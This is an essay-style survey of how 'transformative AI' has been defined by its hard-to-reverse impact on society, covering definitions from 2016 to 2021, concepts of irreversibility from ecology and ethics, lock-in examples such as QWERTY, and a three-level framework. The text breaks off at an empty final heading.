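# Defining transformative AI by hard-to-reverse impact on society

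## What "transformative AI" means and why the term was introduced

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change society on a very large scale. People use the term mainly in AI governance, the field concerned with the laws, norms and institutions that surround the technology. It lets them discuss future systems without first settling what those systems will look like. They have never agreed on one definition.

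In their 2020 paper *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone give one of the widest definitions of transformative AI. They apply the term to a range of possible advances in AI with the "potential to impact society in large and hard-to-reverse ways".

In this definition, "a range of possible advances" means that a new training method, a product or a whole family of systems could qualify. "Potential" means that an advance can count before it has changed anything, and even if it never does. "Impact society" means that an advance is judged by its effects on things like workplaces, elections and power grids, rather than by features of the technology itself. "Large" sets a minimum size for the impact without giving a figure. "Hard-to-reverse" excludes even dramatic changes if people could easily undo them.

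Cremer and Whittlestone give three examples. Machine learning systems could manage safety-critical infrastructure, language models could corrupt the information people find online, and AI could gradually take over a large portion of economically useful work. These systems have little in common technically. For example, a system that balances a power grid doesn't need the command of language required to fill the internet with plausible falsehoods. The definition, which Cremer and Whittlestone call "very broad", groups them together only because of what they might do to the world.

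### Ability and effect

Transformative AI is defined here by its hard-to-reverse impact on society, rather than by its abilities. The term is therefore more like "bestseller" than "licensed driver". A driving licence certifies that someone can handle a car, and it stays valid even if they never drive. Whether a book is a bestseller depends on how many people buy it, so an editor reading the manuscript can say only that it has potential.

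Definitions of advanced AI divide in the same way. Some use a capability threshold, a level of measured or described ability at which a system counts as belonging to a class. The usual example is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which on one common wording arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Cremer and Whittlestone, who use a version of HLMI elsewhere in their paper, add in a footnote that machines only need to have this ability, whether or not anyone has put them to work. Other definitions, including Cremer and Whittlestone's own definition of transformative AI, class AI by its impact on society.

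Whether a forecast concerns AI's capabilities or its impact on society can change the predicted date by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour, which they interpret as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Phrasing alone may explain some of that 69-year gap, but not most of it, since they report that different framings of a single definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. They conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people forecasting different things: a technical capability, its deployment, or a transformed society.

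*Three new reports reviewing research and concepts*, a post announcing a literature review of the field's terms, counts 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. The review separates terms about the aggregate impact on society from terms about critical capabilities, and "transformative AI" has been defined in both ways.

### The wording from 2016 to 2021

The term came into wider use through philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why the grantmaker Open Philanthropy decided to make AI risk a major priority. Open Philanthropy judges a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply, so Karnofsky started from the most significant developments in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and asked whether AI could match them. He defined transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as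 AI that precipitates a transition comparable to, or more significant than, either revolution.

Comparable in what respect, though? The industrial revolution changed incomes, health, energy use and political freedom, over generations and at different speeds, and the definition gives no way to choose among them. Karnofsky conceded that it "leaves a great deal of room for judgment" and offered a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it fits any of three descriptions:

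- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that turns out to drive such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

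The descriptions of science and surveillance both repeat the comparison they were meant to explain. Only the jobs description avoids it, but that description sets a capability threshold, so machines could meet it before any employer had bought one. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but accepted that neither strictly implies the other.

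In a later note, Open Philanthropy reported that most readers of the definition took it to mean something much smaller than intended, on the scale of the popularly discussed "4th industrial revolution". To correct this misreading, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On that chart, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far bigger than the effect of the Black Death or either world war.

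Dafoe's influential research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), deliberately set a lower bar. It defines transformative AI as advanced AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". A footnote places these changes somewhere between the mundane reorganisation of industries and impacts on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is a very wide range. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare the existing definitions and find this one circular, because "radical" needs about as much explanation as "transformative".

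Five months after Dafoe's agenda, the size of the impact in the definition went back up. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults. A note at the back about their research centre, which Dafoe directed, describes transformative AI as systems whose "long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". It gives no number of years for "long-term" and no measure of "profound". The survey itself asked about high-level machine intelligence, which is a capability threshold.

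The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term differently. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, arranges AI by increasing ability, from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo to superintelligence. Transformative AI falls between them. It can go beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence". Horowitz cites a talk by Dafoe for the term, but Horowitz's definition does not mention society. Taken literally, it covers any chatbot that can both translate a letter and write a computer program, whatever its effect on the world. It also excludes superintelligence, which would very likely qualify under Karnofsky's definition. Horowitz does not specify how far beyond one task a system must go.

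In earlier work, Gruetzemacher defined the change by the share of economically useful work in which AI replaces humans, with 50% as the threshold. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that this gives only a lower bound. In 2019 they proposed defining transformative AI as AI that leads to irreversible change in some important domain or aspect of society. Whittlestone's 2020 paper with Cremer softened "irreversible" to "hard-to-reverse". *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) kept that phrase but replaced the 2020 paper's "large" with "significant", which can describe a change of almost any size if it matters enough. Around the same time, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone revised their own paper and settled on "practically irreversible".

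| Year | Source | Link between the AI and the change | Size of the change | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | "precipitates" | agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater | not in the definition |
| 2018 | Horowitz | none required | none required | not in the definition |
| 2018 | Dafoe | "could lead to" | "radical" | not in the definition |
| 2019 | Zhang and Dafoe | "may be" | industrial revolution | not in the definition |
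| 2019 | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | "leads to" | at least one important domain | "irreversible" |
| 2020 | Cremer and Whittlestone | "potential to" | "large" | "hard-to-reverse" |
| 2021 | Cremer and Whittlestone | "potential to" | "significant" | "hard-to-reverse" |
| 2021 | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, revised | "potential to" | all of society | "practically irreversible" |

If transformative AI is defined as AI that *precipitates* a transition, then strictly speaking nobody can identify it until the transition is under way. Defining it by its "potential" avoids this problem, but then whether a system qualifies depends on somebody's forecast. The wording did not include irreversibility until 2019, but the idea is older. Karnofsky had already singled out the agricultural and industrial revolutions because they brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization".

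Authors still mix definitions based on effects with definitions based on capabilities. *Components of strategic clarity*, a later draft report on AI governance, defines the term by effects, combining "extreme and practically irreversible effects" with the comparison to the industrial revolution. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, defines it as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, then quotes Karnofsky's sentence about revolutions as though it meant the same thing. The definitions differ because AI with those capabilities could go unused, while AI that does most jobs badly could still cause the kind of revolution Karnofsky describes.

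### Why anyone wanted so broad a term

Karnofsky thought AI could change society dramatically without matching people across most of what they do. The older terms "human-level AI", "artificial general intelligence" and "high-level machine intelligence" all describe a machine that does match people that broadly, and those who plan around them tend to assume that nothing less could have such an effect. But a system might read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up science enormously, and be useless at everything else. Another might cut the labour needed to interpret surveillance data, and so give governments a power they have never had, though Karnofsky added that whether this counted as transformative would depend on how it played out. The definition also does not depend on whether a machine has anything like human consciousness or emotions.

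The definition includes these possibilities partly because their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. Including them also affects forecasts, because if only some of the many routes to transformative AI require a machine with most human abilities, it could arrive sooner than HLMI. Karnofsky used this reasoning when he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more.

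Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone agree that using the term is good practice in AI policy, because a wide range of possible systems deserves concern. But they call its inclusiveness "a limitation as well as a strength". Authors use "transformative" for different amounts of change and often leave unclear which they mean, so they can misunderstand each other when they discuss forecasts and priorities. In the loosest usage, consultants apply the word to what AI is already doing to businesses. Open Philanthropy's trouble with its own readers suggests that the worry about misunderstanding is justified.

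Dafoe saw a similar trade-off and favoured a wider concept, which lets researchers join the larger conversation about AI, most of which is not about revolutions. It also keeps them alert to developments that start small, since the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. The drawback, Dafoe wrote, is that a wider concept "may take our eyes off the most important impacts".

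A definition of transformative AI can be broad in two separate ways, by including many kinds of machine or many sizes of change. The argument against treating human-level AI as the only target supports including many kinds of machine, but it has no bearing on how large the change must be. Karnofsky's rough definition includes many kinds of machine but sets a high threshold for the change. Dafoe lowered that threshold for separate reasons, and Cremer and Whittlestone's "large" leaves it unspecified. Most of the confusion Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complain of comes from differences over the size of the change.

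Calling AI transformative doesn't imply that its effects are good or bad. Dafoe's list of possible transformations includes vastly greater wealth and health, greater inequality, new tools for repressive governments, and new forms of democratic accountability. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say explicitly that their use of "lock-in", a state in which earlier choices make it very hard to change path, implies nothing about whether the path is good. They suggest that AI might erase or strengthen entrenched inequalities left by colonialism. Either outcome could be large and hard to reverse. People who use the term tend to worry about risks, but the 2020 definition doesn't include that concern.

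The definition leaves open who must find the change hard to reverse, how large it must be, when to judge it, and what early signs would indicate it. A change that no single town could undo may be well within the power of a national government. The 2020 wording can fit both AI that upends only warfare and AI that remakes civilisation. Timing is difficult because a change may become nearly inevitable before its effects are visible. Open Philanthropy suggests that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, long before most of them had arrived, and an observer that year would have had little evidence to point to. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted early warning signs, which they call canaries, but found that they could define them only relative to a specific form or impact of transformative AI.

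## What makes a change in society hard to reverse

Changes in society range from easy to impossible to reverse. A town can undo a new one-way traffic system over a weekend. A country can leave a currency union, but only with years of work and at great expense. Nobody can bring back an unrecorded language after its last speaker dies. "Hard to reverse" could describe either of the last two changes, so a definition that relies on the phrase needs some way to measure the difficulty.

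The AI literature borrowed its measure from ecological economics. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore the way a system performs. It comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. Three variables determine where a change falls:

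- Duration is how long the effects last.
- Revoking cost is what it would cost to undo the change.
- Substitutability is how far something else can do the job of what the change destroyed.

People must decide what they would accept as a substitute for what was lost before they can estimate the cost of reversing a change. Suppose a city demolishes an old railway station. If residents would accept any building that handles as many trains, the revoking cost is the price of a new station. If they want that particular building back, no amount of money can restore it. Verbruggen describes this as choosing how much weight to give the "strict identity" of a valued thing and its "functional performance". Once people have settled the weights, they can measure the difficulty of reversal as a cost, which changes over time. For example, rebuilding the station is cheaper while the site is empty than after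 somebody has built offices on it.

### From a scale to a yes-or-no test

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, the revised version of their 2019 paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone base their definition on Verbruggen's three variables. They call a change irreversible if its effects last a long time, undoing it would be impossible or hugely expensive, and what it creates, destroys or damages has "no functional equivalent". Their wording drops the weighting and keeps only function, so under their definition a new station would make up for the old one.

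They then add a test, because it is very hard to be sure that any change is irreversible in theory. A change in society is *practically* irreversible if nobody can reverse it "given the will, knowledge, and resources of any motivated group". The test applies only once the change exists or has occurred, and a footnote excludes changes that are still under way or only expected.

A change is practically irreversible if reversing it would take more than any motivated group could bring to the task, so only the most capable of these groups matters. The test has only two outcomes. A change slightly beyond that group's means counts as practically irreversible, as does one far beyond them, while a change slightly within its means does not.

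Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe two ways a technology can make a change in society hard to reverse. People can build so much on the technology that their lives come to depend on it, as they have with electricity. The technology can also permanently change incentives and behaviour, as nuclear weapons did for conflict between great powers.

### Cost, power and time

If every government agreed, they could shut down the world's power stations. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call the change electricity brought practically irreversible because eliminating electricity would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, by disrupting things like healthcare and international trade. Their test therefore has to exclude reversals that do serious harm, or electricity, their leading example, would fail it.

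But if the harm done by reversing a change matters, "cannot be reversed" means "cannot be reversed without more harm than anyone should accept", and somebody has to decide how much that is. The test doesn't help, because the group's willingness is already assumed. Read literally, it would make electricity reversible if a world government were fanatical enough to accept the deaths. The obvious fix is to imagine a group that wants the old state back but still cares about everything else people normally care about. Whether a change can be reversed then becomes partly a moral judgment, which is probably unavoidable.

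The phrase "any motivated group" could include hypothetical groups, such as a world government, or only existing ones. If hypothetical groups count, very few changes in society qualify as hard to reverse, since most social arrangements last only because people keep them going, and all of humanity acting together could stop. If only existing groups count, a change can become reversible because countries sign a treaty, even if the technology stays the same. Pols and Romijn (2013) avoid the problem in *Irreversible Social Change* by using two terms. A change is universally irreversible if even all of humanity could not meaningfully undo it, and locally irreversible if some smaller party cannot undo it but a wider effort could. The melting of the Greenland ice sheet is universally irreversible. Large-scale deforestation can be locally irreversible, when the people living there cannot repair the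 damage but an international programme could.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI-driven surveillance could irreversibly change the power of states. The government running such a system presumably has the knowledge and resources to dismantle it but doesn't want to, while its opponents want to but lack the means. The change therefore counts as practically irreversible only if reversing it requires a single real group to have the will, the knowledge and the resources together. But by that standard, a change that everyone likes would also count as practically irreversible, however easy it was to undo, because no group would want to undo it.

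The test also sets no minimum duration, because the underlying definition includes "long-lasting effects" without a figure. Environmental scientists have had the same trouble with the word "irreversible" for decades. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 that made substantive use of either concept. About three quarters of these gave no explicit definition. Just over half tied the concept to a timescale of decades, centuries or millennia, and nearly a fifth gave no timescale or an unclear one. Two influential climate studies in the sample used a "political time horizon" of under a century and an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A change that lasts 300 years would be permanent on the political horizon but temporary on the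 ethical one.

Some effects also disappear on their own. The short essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that would fade by default once people stopped sustaining them from effects that people could reverse if they actively tried. The test of practical irreversibility considers only whether people could actively reverse an effect. A wave of AI-written rumours that no group could correct, but that everyone would forget within five years, would therefore pass the test as worded, and only the separate requirement of long-lasting effects would exclude them.

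Even a firm judgment that a change is practically irreversible may need to be revised later. The highest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels of transformative AI includes systems that could reverse trends "previously thought of as practically irreversible". If later technology can do that, calling a change practically irreversible is a claim about what people can do at a particular date.

### Why irreversibility matters

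Whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it. In one sense everything that happens is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Sunstein (2008) illustrates this in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* with someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and can never get those working hours back. Similarly, if a government builds a highway in May, nothing can change the fact that it used the land for that in May, but it can still remove the highway later. The definition of transformative AI is about whether society can change back in this second sense. A school can't undo the fact that its students wrote last year's essays with a chatbot, but the relevant question is whether it could teach next year's students to write without one.

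Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two more specific ideas in mind. One is the economic idea of option value, the value of keeping a choice open while information is still arriving. His main example comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined officials deciding whether to open a virgin redwood forest to logging.

As a made-up example, suppose logging is worth 60. The forest, if preserved, will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and the officials will know which in a year. If they must decide today, logging looks better, because preservation has an expected value of only 50. But if they wait, they can keep the forest in the good case and log it in the bad one. Even if the delay reduces the value of logging to 55, waiting has an expected value of 77.5. That is 17.5 more than logging today,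 because waiting avoids a choice they couldn't undo. If they could restore a felled forest instantly and for free, they could log today and change their minds later, so waiting would have no such advantage.

Fisher later gave three conditions for the argument: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty should shrink with time, and at least one choice is irreversible. When all three hold, it makes sense to pay extra to avoid the irreversible choice. Sunstein calls this extra amount an "irreversibility premium". On this reading, asking whether an AI technology could have hard-to-reverse effects is useful mainly before it has them, which is when Cremer and Whittlestone want to ask.

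The argument doesn't always support caution, however, because, as Sunstein points out, every option may involve irreversible losses. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, and a shift to nuclear power brings lasting risks of its own. Flexibility can also be harmful, since a constitution is useful partly because it stops later governments from doing as they like. If a country delays an AI medical system to keep its options open, the delay also causes irreversible losses, because some patients whom the system would have saved will die.

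Sunstein's other idea comes from environmental ethics. People who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that the species was different in kind from anything they could get in exchange. They may still limit what they would pay to save it, but they don't value it the way they value money. Similarly, they wouldn't accept an artificial watercourse as a replacement for a wild river, even if it carried the same water. This is Verbruggen's strict identity again. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's phrase "no functional equivalent" leaves it out, so their definition could miss the loss of a craft or ritual whose practical job a machine now does perfectly well.

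Sunstein also notes that irreversibility matters little by itself. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it doesn't call for special precautions. Irreversibility makes an already serious harm worse, which is a good reason for the 2020 definition of transformative AI to also require a "large" impact.

In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) adds an intermediate case in which people can do something to restore the earlier state, but it isn't enough, or outsiders can never know whether it is. Many changes to a society would be like this. If a country restricted AI-written news after ten years of it, and surveys then found trust in the press back at its old level, it would still be hard to tell whether people had recovered their old relationship with the news or formed a new one that led to the same survey results.

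"Irreversible" also means different things in different disciplines. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what sort of thing each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. In thermodynamics, a typical example is heat spreading from a cup of tea into a room. A doctor might call kidney damage irreversible because no treatment will restore the organ. In economics, as Sunstein explains, an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, money that the investor can't recover, such as the price of an advertising campaign. An AI company's spending on a training run is irreversible in this sense once it pays the bill, even if the model changes nothing in society. The medical sense seems closest to what writers on transformative AI have in mind, because it concerns whether anyone can restore a system that used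 to work, though applying it requires some idea of what working well means.

### Irreversible for whom

Pols and Romijn think the puzzles about the word arise because people leave out a party. On their account, a change is always reversible or irreversible *for someone*. Their 2013 paper gives a formal definition, under which a change is irreversible for a party X if it meets three conditions:

- X can expect the effects to last for X's lifetime or longer.
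- X doesn't have, and can't acquire, the capacities and resources to undo them.
- The effects include the loss of something that X has reason to consider non-substitutable, or the creation of something that X has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

The party X can be one person, a village or all of humanity. Specifying X fills the gaps in the test of practical irreversibility. The duration is based on X's lifetime, the resources are X's own rather than those of "any motivated group", and what counts as a substitute depends on X's values. The drawback is that the same change can be reversible for one party and irreversible for another. For example, a 99-year land lease may be reversible for Tanzania but irreversible for the farmers who used the land.

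In *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, Pols and Romijn (2017) examine Sun Biofuels, a British company that leased land in Tanzania's Kisarawe district to grow an oilseed shrub on close to 2,000 hectares. The company destroyed a swamp that had supplied local people with water in the dry months. Some then had to walk up to ten kilometres for water that had been 15 to 30 minutes away. The operation went bankrupt five years after the plantation was started, but the villagers couldn't go back to their old way of life, because the swamp was gone and Tanzanian law had no procedure for returning the land to the villages.

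The plantation was easy to end, but its effects outlasted it. An AI system could likewise have lasting effects even if its owner could easily switch it off. Pols and Romijn also observe that a loss can make later changes harder to reverse. A community that has become poorer can afford fewer repairs, so it may be unable to undo a harm it could once have undone, even though the harm is no bigger.

The 2013 and 2017 papers both separate irreversible change from irreversible harm. Education, for instance, can change someone permanently and benefit them. The 2013 paper counts an irreversible change as a harm to a party if that party has reason to consider at least one of the change's effects harmful, even if the change is good on balance. The 2017 paper uses a stricter test, under which the change must wrongfully leave a community worse off than it would otherwise have been. On both accounts,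 compensation doesn't make a change reversible. For example, bread may compensate a thirsty person for a lost glass of water, but it is no substitute for the water.

Only the first half of this distinction matters for the definition of transformative AI, because the definition covers good changes as well as bad ones. Anyone who argues from "this AI is transformative" to "we should prevent it" has to show separately that it would be harmful.

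### The exclusion of bias

The choice of party matters most for an exclusion in a footnote by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone. They leave racial and gender bias in computer vision and language software out of their framework because, they say, such bias doesn't have the potential to lead to practically irreversible change. They argue that humanity has made much progress on these issues in the past century, so the issues are "reversible to some significant degree".

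There is a reasonable case for excluding bias. A company can retrain or withdraw a face-recognition system that works badly on darker skin, and a motivated regulator could make it do so, so correcting the fault is well within the means of existing groups. A definition that counted every correctable fault would also no longer separate transformative AI from ordinary AI. The authors state explicitly in the footnote that they aren't ignoring bias, so excluding it doesn't imply that it is unimportant.

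But the argument from progress is weak. A century is longer than most lives, so by Pols and Romijn's standard, a wrong that takes a century to put right is irreversible for most of the people who suffer it. The phrase "reversible to some significant degree" also brings back the sliding scale that the test was meant to replace. Reversibility also depends on who can reverse the change. In their 2013 paper, Pols and Romijn discuss anti-gay laws, which a later government might repeal but the people affected can't. They argue that if such a law has no expiry date, policymakers should evaluate it as they would any other permanent change. Someone whom a biased hiring system rejects throughout a career is in much the same position as the people affected by such a law.

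The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's own suggestion that AI might strengthen inequalities left by colonialism, which have already lasted for generations. Biased software used in lending, hiring and policing is one obvious way AI could do this. It would be more consistent to exclude the biased program, which its owner can fix, and judge the social pattern it contributes to by the same test as any other change. Some of these patterns would fail the test, but the footnote gives no reason to think that all of them would.

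### Lock-in and the keyboard

A change can be hard to reverse even when each person could easily undo their own part. Lock-in often works this way when very many people use the same technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, first patented in 1878 and the most widely used layout for nearly 140 years.

The economic historian Paul David made the keyboard famous among economists with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). David gives three reasons why the QWERTY layout was hard to replace. First, typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had, and offices wanted machines that typists could use. Second, the more people used one layout, the cheaper it became for the next person to adopt it. Third, retraining typists was expensive, even though manufacturers could put a different layout on their machines fairly cheaply.

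W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models this kind of story. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. If those who prefer B do so by an amount d, and each earlier adopter adds s to a technology's value, they will still choose A once its lead in adopters is greater than d/s. If enough early arrivals happen to prefer A to push its lead past that point, everyone afterwards chooses A and the lead keeps growing.

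The model shows why the revoking cost depends on time. To win back the next person who prefers B, a government would have to pay a subsidy of s times A's lead, minus d. The subsidy is almost zero just after the threshold and grows to a thousand times s after a thousand more people adopt A. Nobody in the model decides to make the change permanent, and no single adopter could prevent it.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), arguing that there was little good evidence that QWERTY was worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. The study most often cited in Dvorak's favour, by the US Navy during the Second World War, had serious flaws, and a government study in the 1950s found no case for retraining typists on Dvorak. Their later paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguished three situations. Early choices may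 shape an outcome without making it inefficient, lead to an outcome that people regret but could not have foreseen, or lead to an inefficient outcome that people could have avoided with what they knew at the time. Only the last is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that anyone had found a convincing example.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite the 1995 paper, and they don't need QWERTY to be inefficient, because they use "lock-in" for good paths as well as bad ones. But the objection still weakens their example, because if Dvorak is barely better, people may have stayed with QWERTY only because they had no reason to switch. QWERTY's survival for 140 years without a serious attempt to replace it is very little evidence of how hard it would be to replace. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say only that the layout is "very unlikely to change", which is a weaker claim than saying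 that no motivated group could change it.

If most offices still use AI assistants in 2060, they may be unable to work without them, or they may just prefer to keep them. To find out which, someone would have to look at offices that tried to stop using them.

### Claims about very long persistence

Some writers think advanced AI could make changes in society last much longer. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and have institutions pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

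One argument that AI could make institutions hard to change starts with why they have changed in the past. Leaders die, and their successors want different things or misread what the founders wanted. Rivals also overthrow leaders. Digital systems could remove much of this instability. People can copy digital information with error correction, so that it hardly degrades, and store the copies far apart. An AI system doesn't age, and its operators could restore an earlier version to check whether the current one has drifted from its goals. AI systems could also enforce an institution's rules, which has always depended on people who might refuse. Outside enemies would still be a threat, so the strongest form of the claim applies only if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself.

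William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues more broadly that events this century could steer the very long-term future, even without causing human extinction. MacAskill disputes the common view that the effects of anything done today, short of extinction, will eventually fade. He discusses ways early choices could persist, including AI-run institutions, much longer lives for those in power, and the ability to design the values of later generations.

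These are arguments about what is possible. No human institution has lasted even ten thousand years, so we can't check them against history, and one unforeseen cause of change in a million years would be enough to end the lock-in. Still, the point about removing death and succession is a serious one. Both have ended a great many regimes, so removing them would matter over a century as well as over a million years.

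Such an institution would also be the clearest possible case of practical irreversibility, because opponents who wanted to reverse the change would be unable to, and the institution itself would be unwilling. But a definition shouldn't require a change to last this long. Writers most often compare transformative AI to the industrial revolution, and nobody can say whether the effects of that will last a million years.

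### Three cases scored

Pols and Romijn's 2017 paper turns Verbruggen's three variables into a scoring system, with each variable scored from 1 to 3. A higher score means harder to reverse:

| Score | Duration | Revoking cost | Substitutability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a few months or years | the community can manage without help | no notable loss of value |
| 2 | within one generation | substantial, needs some outside help | the community copes, with some lasting loss |
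| 3 | beyond one generation | practically unaffordable | no suitable alternative |

Pols and Romijn gave the destruction of the Kisarawe swamp a 3 on every variable. They gave the villagers' loss of land and access to ancestral graves 3, 2 and 3, because campaigners and journalists had restored some access to the graves. They accept that such scores are partly subjective.

Dependence on electricity, judged for a whole country, also gets three 3s. It has lasted for generations, many people would die if it ended, and nothing else could keep a modern hospital running. QWERTY gets a 3 for duration. It gets perhaps a 2 for revoking cost, since a country would have to retrain almost everyone who types, and a 1 for substitutability, because other layouts do the same job.

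The third case is a firm that starts using a chatbot to answer its customers. After six months it still employs its support staff and could cancel the contract and carry on as before, so it scores 1 on all three variables. After ten years the staff have left and nobody remembers how they handled difficult complaints. The firm could rebuild the department, but it would need outside help and several years, and the service might never be quite as good, so it now scores 2 on each variable.

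The scores still need a cut-off before they give a verdict, and three plausible ones disagree:

| Change | Scores | All three are 3 | Average is at least 2 | Any one is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on electricity | 3, 3, 3 | irreversible | irreversible | irreversible |
| QWERTY layout | 3, 2, 1 | reversible | irreversible | irreversible |
| Chatbot after six months | 1, 1, 1 | reversible | reversible | reversible |
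| Chatbot after ten years | 2, 2, 2 | reversible | irreversible | reversible |

Only electricity and the new chatbot are classified the same way in every column. QWERTY qualifies in the middle column because averaging lets its long duration make up for how easily it can be substituted. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone join their three conditions with "and", so their definition is closest to the strictest cut-off. By that standard, QWERTY, their own illustration of lock-in, isn't practically irreversible because it has a functional equivalent.

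The scores also depend on which party is being assessed. Pols and Romijn scored the loss of plantation jobs in Kisarawe 2, 3 and 3 for the villagers, who had no other paid work nearby and couldn't return to their old farming. If the chatbot replaces a support worker in a town with no other employer, the worker might get those same scores in the month when the firm gets three 1s.

The revoking-cost column doesn't work for humanity as a whole, because it measures how much outside help a community needs to reverse a change, and humanity has no outside help. Humanity can either reverse the change or not, so the yes-or-no test of practical irreversibility makes most sense at this scale. For a country, a firm or a village, Cremer and Whittlestone's "hard-to-reverse" is the better phrase, but anyone who uses it has to say who would find the change hard to reverse and where they put the cut-off.

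## How wide and how large a change has to be

Some irreversible changes are trivial, so a definition of transformative AI based on irreversibility also needs a way to describe the size of a change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use two dimensions: breadth, which is how many areas of life and society a change affects, and extremity, which is how large the change is relative to its period. An AI tutor that only doubled the speed at which children learned would bring an extreme but narrow change. Predictive text has spread to almost every kind of writing but saves most people only a few keystrokes, so its effect is broad but mild.

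Comparing a change with its own period matters because changes that look small now were once enormous. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, which put world GDP per person between about $90 and $200 a year from ancient times until 1800, in 1990 international dollars. By 1850 it had reached $300. A 50% rise over half a century would be slow growth today, but it took GDP per person above the range it had stayed in for thousands of years.

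Neither the breadth nor the size of a change has a unit, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that economists could help to define both more objectively. Breadth is hard to measure because it depends on how people divide society into areas. Nuclear weapons mainly affected one area if only warfare is counted, but at least five if diplomacy, defence budgets, protest movements and scientific research are counted too.

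### The three levels

A superintelligence would meet Gruetzemacher's earlier threshold of 50% of economically useful work, but so would a large collection of narrow programs that each do one kind of job. This ambiguity made forecasting difficult, so *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey by Gruetzemacher and two colleagues, asked about several scenarios.

The later framework has three levels, all of which require practically irreversible change. AI is *narrowly transformative* if it could bring such change mainly within one domain or sector, such as warfare or education. The historical model is nuclear weapons, which changed how great powers deal with each other but had much less effect on how people farm, shop or go to school. AI surveillance is probably narrowly transformative too, if its effects stay mostly within government.

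The middle level is confusingly called *transformative AI*, the same name as the whole class. AI at this level could change most important aspects of life and society, as electricity did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it might plausibly arrive within a decade. They mentioned large language models and offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from recorded data instead of by trial and error.

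*Radically transformative AI* meets the conditions of the middle level and could also either bring extreme and unprecedented changes in measures of human progress and well-being or reverse trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the models for this level.

| Level | Condition besides irreversibility | Historical model | AI examples |
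|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | change mainly in one domain | nuclear weapons | AI that permanently changes warfare or education |
| Transformative | change in most important aspects of life | electricity | scaled language models, advanced offline reinforcement learning |
| Radically transformative | as above, plus extreme change in measures of progress, or reversal of "irreversible" trends | agricultural and industrial revolutions | human-level AI, superintelligence, runaway economic growth |

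### A floor and no ceiling

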